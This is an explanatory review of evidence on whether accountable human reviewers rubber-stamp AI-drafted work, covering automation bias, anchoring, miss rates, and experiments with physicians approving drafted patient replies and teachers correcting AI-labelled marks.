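# Do accountable reviewers rubber-stamp AI-drafted work? The evidence

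## What counts as rubber-stamping and how it is measured

In human review of AI output, an AI system drafts a piece of work and a person checks it, approves it and answers for the result. For example, a doctor might send a patient a reply that a language model wrote, a lawyer might sign an AI-drafted brief, or a programmer might accept AI-written code. The person who reviews the work is called an *accountable reviewer*, whether the duty to answer for it comes from a signature, a profession or a job role.

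Regulators rely heavily on human reviewers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that humans oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and deal with anomalies. Naito (2026) observes in *Flow-by-Flow* that this and similar rules are based on the assumption that reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much they receive. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that adding a person to the process does not by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

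*Rubber-stamping* means approving work without the checking that could have revealed an error, whether or not there was one. A reviewer who approves a flawless draft unread has therefore rubber-stamped it, but missing a subtle mistake after comparing every figure with its source doesn't count. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the harsher phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control after reviewers have lost the time, expertise, evidence or authority to exercise it. Fictional oversight is hard to spot from outside because other people see the approval, and perhaps much later the error, but rarely see whether the reviewer checked the work.

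### How a check fails

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. With a written draft, that usually means not noticing that something is missing, such as a warning that should have been in a reply to a patient.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both omission and commission errors. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a list of requested drugs, one of which was unsafe for that patient. For some patients, the system gave a correct alert. For others, it missed the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one instead. For the rest, it gave no alerts, and the students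 knew this. Students left the unsafe order in place in 49.1% of cases without alerts and 77.8% with faulty alerts (omission). They withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of cases without alerts and 64.3% when a false alert flagged it (commission). A drug reference was available throughout, and the researchers had told students to double-check with it.

*Automation bias* is the acceptance of a machine's output in place of one's own checking, and it is measured against performance on the same task without the machine. In this experiment, students missed 77.8% of errors when the alerts were wrong and 49.1% when they had no alerts, so the bias comes to 28.7 percentage points. The alerts could still be worth using, since correct ones cut the misses to 8.3%. If students reacted the same way however reliable the system was, alerts that were right about as little as 42% of the unsafe drugs would still have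 reduced the total missed.

A reviewer can miss the same error for other reasons. *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable so far. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical review, includes competing tasks and the end of a shift in its description of complacency. Those are better treated separately as a *workload effect*, in which a reviewer misses errors because there is too much to do or too little time, with or without an AI. The distinction matters because hiring a second reviewer may relieve overload without reducing misplaced trust.

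*Anchoring* is the pull of a value or text that somebody has already supplied, whoever supplied it. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Using a statistical model built on the same idea, they found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. They note that a weight of about one half is generally rational for sound, independent advice, so this result is not in itself a sign of a fault. Their separate measure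 of automation bias does capture harm. It is the rate at which wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment, and it was about 7%.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 drafts and 50 of them contain an error. The share of drafts with an error, called the *error prevalence*, is 5%. Reviewer A approves everything, so all 50 errors get through. Reviewer B catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the good drafts. B therefore stops 40 bad drafts and nine or ten good ones, approves about 95% of all drafts, and lets 10 errors through. Reviewer C reads nothing and rejects every twentieth draft to appear careful. C also approves 95% of the drafts, but lets 47 or 48 errors through.

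| Reviewer | Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Approval rate | Errors let through | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approves everything | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| B, checks carefully | 50 | 95% | 10 | 20% | 1% |
| C, rejects at random | 50 | 95% | 47–48 | 95% | 5% |
| B, with a better AI | 10 | 98% | 2 | 20% | 1% |

Two numbers tell these reviewers apart. The *miss rate* is the share of erroneous drafts that a reviewer approves without correcting the error. A *false alarm* is a correct draft that the reviewer rejects or wrongly changes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that meet this fate. Write p for the error prevalence, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, and

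approval rate = p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

When the share of wrong drafts (p) is small, the share of errors a reviewer misses (m) hardly affects the approval rate. With 10 wrong drafts in 1,000, a reviewer who misses every error has an approval rate only one percentage point higher than a perfect reviewer's. B's approval rate rises to 98% on these drafts, although B works exactly as before.

Either rate alone is easy to game, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. Signal detection theory deals with the same problem in the study of perception. The cognitive-science encyclopedia OECS explains that accuracy mixes up how well people can tell two states apart with how ready they are to say yes. The theory's usual index of discrimination, d′, converts the share of errors caught and the share of false alarms into positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the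 first. C scores zero and B about 3.2. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this framework to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI output.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested how reviewers responded to both sound and faulty scores. Twelve people with teaching experience checked an AI's scores for teaching videos and rated how far they agreed with each one. The scores included 80 sound ones and 26 *planted errors*, which are errors that researchers or managers put into a draft on purpose so that they know what a careful reviewer should find. Each planted score was at least two points away from the AI's original on a five-point scale. The experts' ratings separated the planted errors from the sound scores imperfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.77. This means that, given one planted and one sound score chosen at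 random, the experts would agree more with the sound one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

How often reviewers agree is no better a guide than how often they approve. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. In Naito's model, an organisation observes only the errors its reviewers report, so it cannot work out the miss rate from them. In the example above, A's department logs no errors and B's logs 40, so a manager comparing the logs could easily conclude that A receives better drafts.

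Measuring speed can also make rubber-stamping look like productivity. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, a job that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is more productive. Lijo proposes that auditors examine finished work produced with and without AI, without knowing which is which. The defect rate with AI minus the rate without it gives the "excess escaped defects".

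That quantity can improve while the miss rate gets worse. Say an AI cuts the share of flawed drafts from 10% to 5% while the reviewers' miss rate rises from 40% to 60%. Flawed work reaching the customer falls from 4% to 3%, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the flawed drafts.

### Where the evidence comes from

Planting errors lets researchers calculate a miss rate, because they know how many errors there were to find. The result then depends on which errors they choose. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) calls this choice extremely difficult because it requires knowing what types of error occur, how often, and how visible each type is. Earlier spreadsheet experiments had not met that standard, so this study used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 mistakes that people had made naturally. Even careful screening can bias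 a test. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores, keeping only errors that an expert could verify from the video itself. That rule is sensible for a fair test, but it probably excludes some of the errors that reviewers would find hardest to catch.

Omissions are the easiest errors to leave out of a planted-error test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to AI review systems rather than to people. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. If the test had used only inserted mistakes, the pooled score would have been perfect. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system could have scored well by objecting to every sentence.

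Detection rates are also hard to measure reliably when a sample contains few errors. In Jarmak's example, a natural sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors far more densely than they occur in ordinary work. This may overstate how well reviewers ordinarily perform, because they tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

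Activity logs, the records that software keeps of who opened what and for how long, come from real work and can cover thousands of cases. Approving a forty-page file three seconds after opening it strongly suggests rubber-stamping, unless the reviewer had already read it on paper. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research with hospital software logs, found 22 articles that said logs miss activity outside the software. Another common complaint was that logs don't show why people acted as they did. A long viewing time is even weaker evidence of careful review than a short one is of rubber-stamping. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

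Public software projects keep fuller records. A programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before the project merges it, and the hosting site keeps the comments, the timing and any later fixes. The record doesn't include errors that nobody has found, so a *silent defect*, a code error that causes no failed test or other visible warning, looks the same as good code. Jarmak adds that even when the tests pass and a reviewer has examined the changed lines, the record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

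Incidents prove that the failure happens, and often show how. Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 1,058 US cases from the database at the start of June 2026, about 40% involving attorneys and the rest involving people who represented themselves. The vendor Vaquill put the US count at 1,492 by 10 October. These counts don't give a rate, because nobody has counted the AI-drafted filings that lawyers checked properly. UNC Law Library also notes that the visible cases are only those where somebody got caught and the court reported it. The rise of about 40% in four months could come from more use of AI, worse checking, or judges who have learned to look for invented material.

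Surveys can reach workplaces where researchers have no access to the files, but they are weak evidence of whether people check, because reviewers remember the errors they caught and can't remember the ones they missed. If nine in ten reviewers say they check carefully, that is evidence of what they believe about their checking. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), which reviews decades of research on the subject, reports that every empirical study found overconfidence.

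### How many errors reviewers missed before AI

People let errors through in one another's work long before language models wrote any of it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers to 607 peer reviewers of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each paper. After the first paper, two groups of reviewers received different kinds of training and a third received none. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed roughly seven in ten.

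Haste is a poor explanation for the errors reviewers missed. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review covering the same trial, reports that trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes per manuscript and untrained reviewers about 109. Training made only a slight difference to the errors they found.

These figures count errors, whereas a reviewer's verdict concerns the whole paper. A reviewer who finds three fatal flaws and recommends rejection has done the job but still scores three out of nine. Something similar happened in another *BMJ* test, in which the editor, Richard Smith, put eight errors into a paper, sent it to 300 reviewers and found that none spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, one of the 300, listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to supply more if the editors wanted them, which they did not. She later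 wrote to *Times Higher Education* to dispute the conclusions Smith drew about peer review.

Her objection is good, but it does not excuse the reviewers who let a paper pass. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers most often detected biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers identified it. For every paper, fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it identified this flaw, and they also found fewer errors overall.

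Inspecting a spreadsheet is closer to how an office worker checks an AI's analysis. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 undergraduates a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors and took steps to prevent hurried work. Students working alone caught 63% of the errors. Groups of three caught 83%, but no group found an error that none of its members had found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had already caught. The students were also overconfident when they inspected alone. In a 2016 review, Panko reported an average detection rate of 60% across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

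Detection rates vary widely around the average, evidently depending on the material and the error. In one of the studies he covers, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them caught each of the three hardest, fewer than 60% caught even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) again reports that inspectors detected omissions much less often than mechanical or logical errors. For software, the 2016 review reports that single inspectors find 20% to 40% of errors, while *Thinking is Bad* (2008), an earlier summary of the same field, gives 40% to 60%.

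A reviewer who misses half the errors in an AI's draft may be doing about as well as reviewers did before AI. An experiment in which physicians approve AI-drafted replies with planted errors can show that review fails, but not that AI caused the failure. To show that, researchers need a comparison group. They can have some participants work without the machine, as Lyell and colleagues did, which measures the total effect of having it. Or they can keep the draft the same and change only whether it is labelled as AI or human work, as in an experiment where teachers corrected wrong marks. This isolates the effect of beliefs about machines.

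The label comparison matters because some reluctance to correct has little to do with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output when doing so took extra effort. Extra effort would plausibly discourage people from correcting a colleague too. A large share of misses can also occur without machine assistance. In the prescribing experiment, the miss rate with no alerts was nearly two thirds of the miss rate with faulty ones.

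## Physicians approving drafted replies that contained planted errors

Many American clinics let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and the volume of messages has become a burden. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, which the physician edits or sends unchanged. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*.

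In a simulated exercise, the researchers gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained an error:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to pick up urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- general information about stomach viruses, in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

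An error counted as addressed if the physician's edits removed it before they "sent" the reply. This standard measures what reaches the patient, so a physician who noticed the misspelt drug name but left it, thinking the patient would understand, was still counted as having missed it.

Each erroneous draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages*, and epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the range as 13 to 15. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the errors. Only five physicians flagged the child's ketoacidosis. (The counts for each draft imply a slightly higher average, at least 54 misses in 80 reviews or 67.5%, but the gap is too small to matter.)

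Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the erroneous drafts without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without fully fixing the error. A manager who used edits in an activity log as evidence of review would probably conclude that those four had checked the text.

One physician caught all four errors, which is weak evidence that this person reviews differently from the rest. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, about one in 81 would catch all four by luck. A group of 20 would include at least one such physician 22% of the time.

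In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Nineteen of the 20 had just sent at least one reply with an error in it, so at least 14 had both sent a faulty reply and called the drafts safe. The high ratings are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and a physician who noticed nothing wrong with the other four had no reason to complain. A hospital therefore can't use its physicians' satisfaction with AI drafts to judge how well the physicians check those drafts.

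### Twenty physicians and four errors

With only 20 participants, the miss rates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for similar physicians runs from about 43% to 82%, and even 43% would worry a patient. Having only four planted errors is a more serious limitation, because a different four could have produced a very different average miss rate.

Having only four errors also limits what the experiment can show about kinds of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that Biro's physicians caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. One would expect omissions to be harder to find, as they were for spreadsheet inspectors. A physician can spot a misspelt drug in the draft itself, but to catch the omitted ketoacidosis they have to read the parent's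 message and work out what the draft should have said. With so few errors, one unusually easy omission or one unusually hard typo could hide a real difference.

Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI output, found that language models were much better at detecting added or altered facts than missing ones. They tested eight ways of asking a model to compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. Depending on the method, the models told a note with an added or altered fact apart from a clean version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A hospital that added a similar AI check after physician review would therefore get little help with replies like the one about the sick child.

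An error prevalence of 4 in 18, or 22%, may not be high for ordinary work. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians audited 100 AI-drafted portal messages and flagged at least one error in 57 of them, though many of the errors were breaches of workflow rules, which few people would consider as serious as a missed emergency. Error counts also depend heavily on the reviewer. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-written notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% and a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Drafts that could kill a child presumably make up a much smaller share than any of these figures.

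The audit also suggests that physicians can find many faults in AI drafts when that is their task. Biro's physicians were answering patients instead. Biro and colleagues suggest that they missed errors out of complacency, since most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every physician saw the same mixture of good and bad drafts. The researchers also offer workload as an explanation, but they did not vary it.

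### What the physicians would have written themselves

Biro's experiment measured how often physicians missed errors in AI drafts, but it can't show whether using AI caused the misses, because nobody reviewed the same errors in a human colleague's drafts or answered the messages without a draft. The missing comparison matters more for some errors than for others. A physician who wrote the reply from scratch could not have overlooked the AI's typo, though they might have made a different one. A physician who had not kept up with vaccination guidance would probably have given the same outdated advice unaided. A draft could do the most harm in the ketoacidosis case. Without one, the physician has to decide what is wrong with the child, but a physician given a fluent paragraph about stomach viruses can skip that step. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the 15 physicians who missed the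 ketoacidosis would have recognised it without the draft.

Clinical writing done without AI is also an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind in the one collection for which the paper gives a breakdown. No human checked these findings, so the true figure may be lower.

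*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did include an unaided condition. Nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital group answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling the model how to revise its draft. Other surgeons from the group rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 14 of the 144 unaided answers as harmful, compared with 7 of those edited directly and 5 of those revised by instruction. The drafts also improved accuracy and completeness.

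The surgeons achieved this while changing only 34 of the 144 drafts in the direct-editing condition. Some corrections were important. When one draft assured patients that nobody would put a needle in their eye, a surgeon changed the answer to yes. But the surgeons also let through advice that they would not have given. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in a recommendation of one week because it was "not completely wrong".

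The safety result warrants caution. Unaided answers averaged 90 characters and edited ones 335, so the raters could probably tell them apart, and a terse answer may look more dangerous than it is. Sharma and colleagues also planted no errors, so their study doesn't show how many serious mistakes the surgeons would have missed. Their result is still compatible with Biro's, because if most drafts are good, physicians can miss most of the errors in the bad ones and still send fewer harmful replies than they would have written alone.

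### Wrong advice compared with right advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan did the same task and only the quality of the AI's advice varied. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written descriptions. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both.

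The recommendations were unmodified for 22 physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other 22. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score, described in the trial's registration (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025, *Trust or Verify*). Physicians earn points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose each one, their top diagnosis, and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

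| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The averages understate the effect of the wrong advice, because three of the six cases came with sound advice in both groups. If the errors didn't affect scores on those three, the unadjusted difference of 11.6 points comes entirely from the other three, where it would be about 23 points. On that assumption, physicians would have scored about 62% when the advice was wrong.

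Qazi and colleagues attribute the decline to automation bias, but their trial can't establish that because both groups had AI advice. The physicians with flawed recommendations may have missed the benefit of good advice but done no worse than they would have without AI. Another trial by Qazi's team makes this plausible. Among its 58 physicians, those with GPT-4o scored 71% and those with conventional resources scored 43%, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works. The two trials are not directly comparable, since the cases may have differed in difficulty and the participants in skill. But the 62% that physicians scored with wrong advice may well be no lower than they would have scored unaided.

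The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. The sample was a little smaller than planned (22 in each group instead of 25), but this hardly matters given the size of the effect. A bigger limitation is that the task differed from ordinary review. The physicians weren't asked to approve a finished text, and they could ignore the AI altogether.

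### Physicians who answered before they saw the AI

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent experiment, includes the missing baseline. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The AI, which ran on the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout, made its own errors, and the researchers planted none.

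Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers, while 23 right answers became wrong. The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong:

| AI's answer | Decisions | Physician wrong before seeing it | Physician wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 171 (27%) | 67 (10%) |
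| Wrong | 92 | 44 (48%) | 61 (66%) |
| All | 736 | 215 (29%) | 128 (17%) |

When the AI was wrong, the physicians ended up wrong 66% of the time. This is almost the same as the miss rate in Biro's experiment, but the tasks were so different that the match is a coincidence. Unlike Biro's experiment, this study has a baseline. Physicians were wrong on 48% of these decisions before they saw the AI's answer, so its advice added about 18 percentage points. Of the 61 final errors, 44 were present before the advice. The medical students in the prescribing experiment showed a similar pattern.

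The first column of errors also shows that physicians working alone did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so the same questions are evidently difficult for both. Planting an error in an easy case tests whether the reviewer is paying attention. But a model's natural errors may occur on questions where an attentive reviewer doesn't know the answer either, and more time or diligence would not help much with those.

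The 18-point figure could be too low for physicians reviewing drafts, because Chanda's physicians committed to an answer before the AI could influence them, whereas a physician with a drafted reply usually sees it before forming a view. It could also be too high, because a multiple-choice answer is easier to abandon than a reply about to go to a real patient.

Whether physicians kept a correct answer seemed to depend on how they judged the AI's citations. In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and nobody randomised the citations. Physicians whom the AI had already half persuaded may also have been readier to see support in its sources. Even so, the finding suggests that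 source links may not solve the problem, since the physicians had looked at the sources and judged them before they gave up the right answer.

### Cases where clinical review worked

Some clinical evidence is more favourable to reviewers. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That leaves about one in eight of the original errors, a far better result than Biro's physicians achieved. The kind of error may explain much of the gap. A misheard word often produces nonsense, while a language model's mistake about a stomach virus reads perfectly well. The same review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

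*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying an AI's assessments. Some physicians received a report from the chatbot before seeing the patient, and others did not. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

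This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because the researchers planted no errors in the reports. If an AI's assessment matches what the physician would have concluded, the notes won't show whether the physician copied it. The physicians also saw the patients and could notice a symptom that the report had left out, whereas a physician who approves a portal reply may have only the patient's message to check the draft against.

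## Teachers correcting wrong marks labelled as AI or human

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people correct a colleague's mistake more readily than an AI's. The study showed teachers the same wrong mark and changed only whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Biro's study couldn't make this comparison because its physicians reviewed only AI drafts.

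The 1,339 participants were working teachers from across Greece. Each saw one exercise in their own subject, with a list stating which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. They then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. For about half the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. A label, also assigned at random, attributed the 5 either to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

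The outcome, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

If the fair mark is 8 and a teacher raises the wrong mark of 5 to 6, the gap is |6 − 8| = 2. Keeping the 5 gives a gap of 3, and awarding 8 gives a gap of zero. Awarding 10 also gives a gap of 2, but the results held when the researchers excluded marks that overshot the fair mark.

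| Supplied mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.300 points, or 22%, compared with the human label, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. Without those adjustments, the difference is 0.200 points, or 14%. Both estimates show a larger gap under the AI label, but the 22% is best treated as approximate.

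When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect of 0.300, the same as for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the label's effects on harsh and lenient marks in a model combining all the teachers. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the two groups as independent, is less conclusive. It gives a difference of about 0.41 points, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.96. The public part of the trial's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a plan to compare only the two labels, with 600 teachers, and doesn't mention harsh and lenient errors. The AI label probably makes teachers slower to correct harsh marks, but it is much less certain that it has no such effect on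 lenient ones.

Teachers treated lenient marks similarly whether they were labelled as coming from AI or a colleague, and on average corrected less than half of the error in both cases. The gap for lenient AI marks was 1.813, larger than the gap for harsh marks under either label, so about 60% of the three-point error remained. Some teachers may have been unwilling to give a student 2 out of 10. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, describes teachers as returning the inflated AI grade to its fair level, but the averages don't support this.

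### How much of the failure was anchoring

When a mark that was too harsh was labelled as human, the average teacher's mark was still 1.384 points from the fair mark. This left 46% of the original error uncorrected, compared with 53% under the AI label. If every teacher would have given an 8 without seeing another mark, anchoring on a colleague's mark accounts for 1.384 points of error and the AI label adds another 0.2 to 0.3. On that assumption, more than four fifths of the error under the AI label would also have occurred with a human first marker.

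The pathologists who estimated tumour cells also gave an AI's figure about half the weight, but they had more reason to. The AI's estimate added information on a hard question, whereas the teachers had a list that showed the correct answer.

The experiment can't confirm this split because every teacher saw a suggested mark, and some would have given a mark other than 8 without one. In a warm-up task, teachers graded one of three sample exercises, depending on their subject, and the standard deviation of their marks was more than two points. Part of that spread comes from the different exercises, but part is presumably ordinary disagreement about what an answer is worth. The 1.384 points are therefore better read as an upper limit on the anchoring effect than as a measurement of it. The same team has registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which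 a third of a planned 1,500 teachers would receive no suggested mark. The registry entry lists no results.

An older study of British school examinations includes the missing comparison, though without AI. In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007), two experienced examiners per subject re-marked 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English. Each examiner marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments removed and another 100 with them visible.

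| Experienced examiners' re-marks | First marks removed | First marks visible |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Greek: same mark as the first examiner | 17% | 50% |
| Classical Greek: average difference (out of 60) | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| English: same mark as the first examiner | 3% | 36% |
| English: average difference (out of 40) | 5.64 | 1.84 |

The English examiners were more generous than the original markers, but only when they couldn't see the original marks. They gave an average of 25.3 when they marked blind and 22.7 when they could see the original marks, which averaged 22.1. Applying the weight-of-advice formula to these averages gives the original marks and comments a weight of 0.8.

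None of this proves that the examiners did worse when they could see the earlier marks. Nobody had planted errors in the scripts, and as Vidal Rodeiro points out, a first examiner's comments may draw attention to merits the second would have missed. But the examiners don't seem to have agreed more because they worked less. They marked five or six scripts an hour either way, so an activity log would have shown ten or twelve minutes of apparently independent marking per script in both cases.

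Anchoring also affected the marking of university politics exams. Garry, McCool and O'Neill (2005), in *Are Moderators Moderate?*, found that moderators who saw the first mark stayed closer to it than two independent markers were to each other. The same problem may arise when schools ask teachers to approve AI marks.

Experiments with physicians also suggest that the quality of advice matters more than its label. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists and other physicians diagnosed patients using right or wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label made no detectable difference to either group. A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians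 were more accurate when the advice was labelled as AI. The advice in that study was correct, so following it more closely improved accuracy. The AI label therefore did harm in one experiment, had no detectable effect in another and helped in a third.

### Why the AI label might have mattered

After entering their mark, the Greek teachers rated the original grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for that grader's mark. The researchers used these ratings in a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It multiplies the label's effect on a rating by that rating's association with the gap. For example, if the AI label raised perceived ability by one point, and each extra point of perceived ability went with a gap 0.2 points larger, then 0.2 points of the label's effect would run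 through perceived ability.

For harsh marks, perceived ability accounts for 0.218 of the 0.300 points (73%) in the analysis, and perceived responsibility for 0.143 (47%). The two shares add up to 120%, so they must overlap. Teachers who rated the grader highly on one quality also tended to rate it highly on the others. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness itself makes a grader look competent, so teachers let a strict AI's mark stand.

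The analysis is only suggestive, as the researchers acknowledge, because they randomised the label but not teachers' opinions of the grader. Teachers also rated the grader after deciding whether to change the mark, so the decision may have shaped the rating instead of the other way round. A teacher who had just left a 5 unchanged had a reason to describe the grader as capable.

The published account also contradicts itself about perceived ability. In one place, the AI label goes with higher perceived ability in the harsh case. In another, teachers rate human graders as more able in both cases, and Megalokonomou told Dolan that teachers considered the AI less competent than a colleague. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the multiplication gives a positive number only if teachers who rated the grader as less able corrected its marks less, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation.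 The label's effect on marks doesn't depend on any of this, but the reason for the effect remains unknown.

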